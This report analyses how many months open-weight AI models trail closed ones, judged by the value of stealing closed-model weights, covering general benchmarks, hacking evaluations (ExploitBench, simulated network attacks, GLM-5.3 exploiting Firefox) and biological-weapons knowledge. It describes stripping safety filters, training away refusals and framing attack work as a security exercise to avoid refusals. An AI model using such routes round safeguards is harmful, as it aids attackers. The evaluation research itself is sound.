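The capability gap, or difference in score, changes only when one side releases a better model. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Ergo scored 323. A thief would normally compare a stolen model with Kimi, since anyone can download Kimi. Ergo's longer lag matters only to someone who can't or won't use a Chinese model such as Kimi.

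### How Epoch AI arrived at four months

No single test can compare models over several years, because older models get nearly every question wrong and the best new ones soon get nearly every question right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to place models and tests on one scale. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, B's two results link the tests, so A and C can be compared.

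Epoch AI's index gives each model an ability score C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the test is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where the model's ability equals the test's difficulty. The software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results. On a test with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model with an index score of 150 has an expected score of 50%, and a model 8 points higher on the index has an expected score of 83%. If the slope were 0.1, the better model's expected score would be only 69%. Epoch AI requires at least four test results before it gives a model an index score, and it may revise old scores when new results come in.

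Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day was the time between that date and the day itself.

To decide what counted as significantly better, Epoch AI repeatedly drew test results at random from its full collection, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score from each draw. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. It compared the two models within the same recalculation, which matters because a set of results that raises one model's score will often raise the other's too.

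The 5% rule favors open-weight models. A closed model could come out ahead in 19 of every 20 recalculations and still count as matched. Poorer data also shortens the lag under this rule, because more uncertainty makes it harder to show that the closed model is better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. That is probably the better figure for judging a theft, because failing to prove that two models differ is not much evidence that they are equal. An 8-point lead that shrank steadily to zero over six months would be worth 24 point-months to a thief, compared with 16 over four months.

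The capability gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. Its fuller calculation gave a lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14). It averaged the lag over levels of ability, whereas the later four-month figure is an average over days. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

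### One model, two months behind or eight

The estimated lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, depends heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from a set of difficult tests into an Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used that index to put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag for any leading open-weight model in the comparison. DeepSeek's own technical report, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, gives a lag of about 3 to 6 months.

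The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI noted that V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models only two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI chose its own tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit a result.

CAISI's scale resembles Epoch AI's but uses individual questions and gives them all the same slope. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

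The same disagreement came up over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI's detailed results suggest why. On three public mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as the best closed models. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 42%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview 80%.

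A 2026 comparison of models on 17 benchmarks found a similar split, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each one and the first open-weight model to do so.

Some of the difference between public and private tests is probably due to difficulty rather than secrecy. The public mathematics tests are far easier for current models than PortBench, and a test can't show much of a gap when every good model scores above 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public but further from being solved, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the closed models scored between 81% and 90%.

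### Different kinds of work

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, repeated the comparison on 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures. The lag averaged just under five months but varied widely between measures. In coding, the lag had shrunk from 15 months to a month or two.

Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR to compare the length of tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete half the time. Its fit to the data put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla interpreted this to mean that the best closed models could do eight-to-twelve-hour jobs that open-weight models couldn't yet do reliably, while both could manage shorter ones. A thief would therefore gain little from a stolen model on a two-hour task.

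Mozilla also reports that Kimi K3 debuted first in a ranking of models for building website interfaces, but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work. If those points work like chess ratings, people would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The difference was much larger when models had to find several facts in a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and by six to seven months on its hacking index.

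Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with particular closed models on tests of coding, web research and office tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on these tests, but the team preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it. A thief who stole only the weights wouldn't get that software. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the model was probably better at benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was six months behind overall.

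| Source | Date of estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
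| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 measures | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on public and private tests | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 93 days |

### Errors that hide or exaggerate the lag

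Most of these estimates rely heavily on public tests, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for those tests. If so, the true lag is longer than the indexes suggest. The lag appears about four months longer on the private tests, though part of that difference comes from the tests' difficulty. Even private tests consist mostly of neat tasks with checkable answers, and developers can train models on tasks of that kind, so the lag in ordinary work could be longer still.

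Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. People who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run the model through another hosting company, whose setup may have faults that lower the score. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running GLM-5.2 itself, and it checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. The model's mathematics scores were still 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai recommended. An error of that size would change some close results, but it would not explain the difference between 42% and 78% on PortBench. Closed developers also sometimes have an advantage on private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to problems from FrontierMath.

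CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safety filters when it measured their ability. A thief who stole the models would not have those filters either, so the comparison is unusually relevant to theft.

Open-weight models can seem further behind than they are when nobody has tested the newest ones. In October 2025, the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was the May version of DeepSeek-R1, more than 10 points below GPT-5. Epoch AI warned at the time that this probably overstated the gap. It later gave a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 a score of 145.8, about 4 points below GPT-5.

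The largest omission is the time before a closed model's release, which can be much longer than the nine weeks between Mythos Preview's announcement and Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. They mention these delays to show that safety testing before release is nothing new, which is a fair reason to ignore them when comparing one year with another, but not when judging the value of a theft. If Fable 5.1 had also been released 114 days after its training ended, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on December 3 would have been nearly seven months counted from the end of training, rather than three months counted from release. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, but those don't help anyone who needs a model to download.

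The errors that understate the lag seem larger than those that overstate it. For a thief who wants general ability, it is therefore better to estimate that open-weight models trail released closed models by about six months than by three. The best unreleased models are probably further ahead.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Much of the drop in the estimated lag, from about a year in Epoch AI's 2024 report to three months in 2025, comes from a change of method rather than from open models catching up. The three-month figure is an average going back to January 2023, so it includes the period in which the earlier report found a lag of about a year.

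Yaroslavvb's figures, which use one method throughout, show the lag falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for V4 Pro. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a similar chart with Epoch AI's index and got a curve without the steep drop at the end. Older models score very low on the Intelligence Index because its tests are hard enough for today's models, so the early lags calculated from it are less reliable.

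Dborin extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. He didn't believe this projection, because the average of the 18 separate measures had stayed flat and the lag on most of them had grown moderately, while coding had improved enormously. On that date, Raschka's comparison put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, which the company's *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general ability across all its tests. Still, a three-month lag makes it unlikely that open-weight models had caught up.

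Cloutier and colleagues see a clear trend in which each generation of open-weight models takes half as long as the last to catch up with the first closed model of its era. The updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and the more recent catch-ups took 4.8 and 6 months. The 6-month catch-up was less than a third shorter than R1's. They also covered only three eras and chose different models and tests for each, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. However, METR had apparently tested few recent open-weight models, so that forecast is based on little data.

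However, the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. Raschka's release-day figures rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 130 for R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Mozilla's count, the gap on Epoch AI's index was 5 points on September 1, 2026, below the average of 8 for the start of the year, but a single day's figure depends heavily on who released a model last.

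Open-weight models have almost certainly caught up a good deal in coding, where the change is too large to be explained by the measurement method. In general ability, they have trailed closed models by somewhere between two and ten months since early 2025, and the trend differs between measures. Even if the lag stays the same in months, the closed models' advantage can grow if progress speeds up. Mowshowitz thinks open-weight models are fewer months behind than they used to be, but that each month now brings more progress, so a thief could gain as much from stealing a model with a shorter lead.

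In Cloutier and colleagues' account, the lag grows when a closed developer makes an advance, as OpenAI did with o1, and shrinks as other companies work out what it did, sometimes with the help of distillation. The lag after the next such advance will depend on how hard that advance is to copy. Past averages can't predict this, which is a reason not to extend any of these trend lines very far.

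## Whether the gap is wider for hacking ability

Two groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones both in general ability and at hacking, and they disagree about which gap is wider. In July 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind the best closed models overall but only about four months behind at hacking. Epoch AI estimated in May that the general lag averaged four months, but that October its researcher Barry put the hacking lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

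The hacking figure also depends on the kind of test.

### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

In tests it published in July, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little experience of security, and the hardest 8 suit an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

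GLM-5.2 did about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The long test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model at hacking.

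AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track during a long task. The difference affects how much an attacker would gain by stealing a closed model. If open-weight models mostly lose track, an attacker might fix the problem with better software around a downloaded model, which would cost far less than breaking into an AI company, whereas a missing skill is harder to supply.

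The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus. Repeated attempts would help with short tasks that depend partly on luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. But someone who stole Opus would pay only for chips and electricity, not Anthropic's prices, so each run might cost them a good deal less than $85.

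### Kimi K3 and zero out of 41

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their tests. One was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. A model receives a version of V8 with a known flaw, along with the official fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It gets partial credit for progress toward full code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code they choose.

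Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models scored about 76%, according to the institutes' chart. The American models achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 never did, so its whole score came from partial progress.

Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 is strong evidence that it was far behind the American models. A model that succeeded about half the time, as they did, would almost never fail all 41. Even a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail them all only about one time in twenty (0.93 to the power of 41 is 0.05), so Kimi K3's true success rate on such tasks was probably below 7%.

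The result doesn't show that the true success rate was zero. A model with a 2% chance on each task would fail all 41 about 44% of the time. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts with that model would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a flaw once may well do so again, and some flaws are much harder than others. Still, a model that scored zero could be useful to an attacker who can retry many times.

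The result is also weak evidence about attacks that don't involve a browser. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, whereas the two best publicly released closed models had finished it in six and seven.

With so few runs, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with anything from 35% to 93%. The closed models are very probably better, but the runs don't show by how much. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, has no penalty for setting off alarms and was built with a route to the end, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would do against well-defended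 companies.

Kimi K3 was much closer to the best closed models in general ability than in these exploit results. Moonshot's possible use of distillation may partly explain the difference.

### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

Z.ai's next model was much better at building attacks. When the company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, Z.ai would test the model and strengthen its controls, and selected security partners could use it.

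Reporters Baptista and Chen describe those controls as systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT License. The delay gave defenders two extra weeks, a useful but small addition to a lag of several months.

By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding known flaws but not at turning them into attacks. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, the company reported 84.5%. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) compares this with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4%, more than double its previous model's score but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105, or about 12%,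 with two hours for each, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

The improvement took two months. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributed all of it to further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2. Part of that training was practice at hacking tasks. An open-weight developer can apparently gain a lot of hacking ability quickly by training for it.

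Outside testers broadly confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In its September 17 assessment, summarised in Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best was 44.4%.

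The table sets CAISI's ExploitBench results beside those from the joint assessment.

| Assessment in 2026 | Open-weight model | Leading closed models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 8 | GLM-5.2, 21% | Mythos Preview, 57% | 36 points |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July 23 | Kimi K3, 32% | About 76% | 44 points |
| CAISI, September 17, from Vonk | GLM-5.3, 61% | 100% | 39 points |

Open-weight models nearly tripled their score in about two months, but the gap hardly changed because closed models improved too. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because in September CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. This raises scores, and since no model can score above 100%, the last row may understate the gap.

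GLM-5.3 looks closer to the frontier in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), partly because they compared it with an older model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On another 100 tasks, in widely used open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did.

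Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when customers distrust free ones. But CAISI has no product to sell, and its estimate of a four-month gap also puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best closed models in April.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each with several stages that depended on one another. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). It still trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

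Irregular also found that some high scores may partly reflect memory of public code. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code, although in some of these it had already found the flaw by other means. Such memories are much less useful against private software. Closed models do this too, so it probably inflates all the scores more than it distorts the gap between them.

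ExploitBench has a different weakness, in that its score doesn't cleanly measure the ability to exploit a given flaw. According to noze, only 36% to 83% of the stages a model got credit for, depending on the model, involved the flaw that the task was about. In the other cases the model had found another way through, which would still be useful to a real attacker.

### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on software that people use. The model built attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model only the information available when each version came out.

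GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each time, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The model never refused, but the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

Repeating the attack costs about $1,000 once everything is in place. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in all, including early trials and a realistic test environment. A criminal group might spend less on testing, but its first working attack would probably still cost more than $1,000. Even Epoch AI's total is only about a hundredth of the $10 million that RAND gives as the upper cost of a standard state operation, so stealing a closed model for this job would be a poor investment.

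Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a related task, turning flaws in Firefox into working attacks. The model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and both attacks worked only in a test version without some of the browser's normal protections. GLM-5.3 overcame the protections of the released browser. The experiments gave the models different help and different amounts of time, but they suggest that a free model in the autumn could do what a leading closed model couldn't at the start of the year.

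The Firefox attacks may already be harder to repeat, because those on the latest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it. Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts on Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models. Vonk reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of an Anthropic researcher's attention, for about $20 at Z.ai's prices.

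A stolen model might still offer much more than an open-weight one where the source code isn't public. An attacker then has to examine the compiled program to work out what a fix changed. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, but Ament and colleagues had not tried it with an open-weight model.

### Models without their filters

CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for the July, September and joint hacking assessments, as it did in its tests of general ability, so the scores show roughly how capable a stolen copy would be. Paying customers get more restricted versions, so an ordinary criminal may find a free open-weight model more useful than a better closed one that blocks the request.

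The match isn't perfect, because CAISI's July assessment left every model's refusal training in place, and a thief could try to remove it. If a closed model refused some tasks, its score understates what the stolen copy could do.

AISI thinks its results probably understate the open-weight models' ability slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined attacker could spend months adjusting a downloaded model and the software around it. A thief could do the same with a stolen model, but would have less time before free models caught up with it. None of this seems large enough to explain a difference like 9% against 44% on ExploitGym.

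### Four months or six to seven

CAISI's estimate of four months and Epoch AI's of six to seven are both for GLM-5.3, and they may place it level with closed models from about the same time. Four months before Z.ai announced the model was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's result as a comparison between "today's best open-weight model" and the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Counting back from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April. If Epoch AI counted from October, most of the disagreement comes from the two months that had passed since GLM-5.3 came out.

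That would also explain why Epoch AI's lag looked so much longer for hacking than for general ability. Its four-month general figure is an average over the first five months of 2026, when new open-weight models kept coming out. In July, Kimi K3 scored about as high on the general index as GPT-5.5, which was released in April. If no better open-weight model had come out by mid-October, the general lag would also have been about six months by then.

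Other estimates fall in the same range. One study measured the length of hacking tasks that models can handle, using 291 tasks and time estimates from ten security professionals. According to Jack Clark's summary, as relayed by 4o4-ai, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours, and the open-weight GLM-5 trailed by 5.7 months. Measured in months, open-weight models don't seem clearly further behind at hacking than they are in general.

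Kimi K3.1 Pro may have changed this since. Ament and colleagues noted in October that early test results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at hacking. But Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights in November, so those earlier results may not describe the model that people can download.

### Difficulty, length and sudden advances

On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind at all four difficulty levels, so the lag did not appear to grow with difficulty. The hardest level had only eight tasks, however, so a somewhat longer lag there could have gone undetected.

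But the same lag can make a much bigger practical difference on hard tasks. Suppose one model has ten times another's odds of success on every task, which is a lead of 400 points on CAISI's scale. If the weaker model solves an easy task 90% of the time, the stronger one solves it 99% of the time, a difference an attacker would barely notice. If the weaker model solves a hard task 5% of the time, the stronger one solves it about 34% of the time, nearly seven times as often.

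The best American model scored 1.6 times as high as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and 4.7 times as high on ExploitGym, whose tasks were harder for both models. Stealing the American model would therefore help a thief more against difficult targets than the lag in months would suggest, and less against easy ones.

The lag between open-weight and closed models seems somewhat longer for attacks with many steps, but the evidence is thin because AISI has only a few simulated networks. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. On average, it completed 60% as many steps as the leading closed models, but it finished the 32-step attack much less often, as one would expect when small weaknesses add up.

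Sudden advances by closed developers seem to matter most. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, though its real-world advantage at finding flaws was unclear. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind at hacking by CAISI's measure, but the model it matched, Opus 4.6, predated the jump to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's set of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview could take full control of targets, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 couldn't take full control of any. A lag measured in months doesn't show a difference like that until open-weight models have closed it.

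If open-weight models had stayed four months behind the trend, they would have taken about eleven months to match a model seven months ahead of it. By Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 took just over four months, or nearly five counting from the release of its weights. Z.ai's training for hacking seems to have produced its own jump in hacking ability, though this is only one case.

So someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had an ability that nobody could download until late August. In July, the closed developers' best models achieved full code execution on about half of the flaws in ExploitBench, whereas Mythos Preview had built complete exploits in 14% of its attempts in Anthropic's tests. The testers ran the benchmark differently, so the improvement may be smaller than the difference between those figures. But someone who stole one of the July models would probably still have had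 a large advantage in the autumn over anyone using GLM-5.3, at least against difficult targets.

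## Whether the gap is wider for biological weapons knowledge

Companies can sometimes fix software within weeks, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new disease that fast. A small group could therefore do more harm with a biological weapon than with almost any computer attack, and a closed model well ahead in this field might be worth stealing for that reason alone. Researchers have published much less about the gap between open-weight and closed models in biological weapons knowledge than in hacking. The published work suggests that open-weight models trail by months here too, though developers could widen the gap by choosing what their models learn.

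### Scores on biology tests

SaferAI made the closest thing to a direct comparison. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Other testers found roughly the same lag for GLM-5.2 in general ability and hacking. But "a few months" is too vague to rule out a real difference between the two fields.

CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 for biological abilities linked to weapons. Its two science tests mix biology with physics and chemistry. On graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, and the closed models scored between 91% and 96%. On science olympiad problems, it scored 75%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference from GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. Scores on exam questions like these are weak evidence of whether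 a model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to that. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in laboratory work with viruses but leave out openly hazardous material. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. A year later SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that.

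The outer filter for biological content was off during the assessment, and GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions, so the 52.0% result is a fair estimate of what a thief would get from the model. SecureBio also compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models but didn't estimate how many months behind those models were.

Since early 2025, open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by two to ten months. If the lag in virology is similar, an open-weight model probably matched o3 by early 2026 at the latest, and anyone can now download a model that beats most virologists on this test. A stolen model would then add only its ability beyond o3's, which for GPT-5.5 was about 8 points.

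Refusals make comparisons like this harder for biology than for hacking. On another SecureBio test, about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Suppose a closed model refuses 35% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 39%, and an open-weight model that answers everything and gets 45% right looks better. But a thief who trained away the refusals would have a model that scored about 60%, unless the refused questions were harder.

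SecureBio now combines its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, which works like Epoch AI's general index, and publishes scores for models from nine companies. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* explains that some newer models score lower on this index than older ones in the same family because they refuse more. Using such scores to calculate how far open models lag behind closed ones would understate the lag that matters for stolen weights.

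### Willingness to answer

Several striking findings about open-weight models and biology concern only whether the models answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky requests, ten times each. Fifteen biologists and biosecurity specialists wrote the requests, and the researchers thought a model should refuse all of them from an ordinary user. They retested four of the closed models on July 2, 2026.

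| Model | Weights | Refused, first run | Refused, July run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | Not repeated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | Not repeated |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | Not repeated |

Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398, and adding five other permissive models raised the total only to 388, so a user gains little by trying several models. But the graders checked only whether a reply contained what the user had asked for, not whether it was correct, and a weak model that answers everything may be wrong most of the time.

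CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. These findings have the same limit because CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is right if the open-weight models are nearly as good at biology as the closed ones. But SecureBio's evidence is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in general capabilities, and the lag in biology may be different.

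A model's willingness to answer matters much less to a thief than its ability, because a thief can usually train away refusals. Some refusals don't come from the weights at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused much more in July because Google had added a check outside the model, which by then accounted for almost all of its refusals. A thief who copied the weights would not get that check.

### Taking the knowledge out

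Refusal training teaches a model not to use something it knows. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can retrain them. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper says that the best protections added after the main training usually fail within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights), or a couple of hundred at most.

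The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents related to biological risks. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* reports that the filtered models did little better than random guessing on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but kept their general abilities, and that filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

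The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of text about biological risks. The filtered models still scored well below a model trained on unfiltered text. Casper, who worked on the study, says filtering made the models about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods applied after training.

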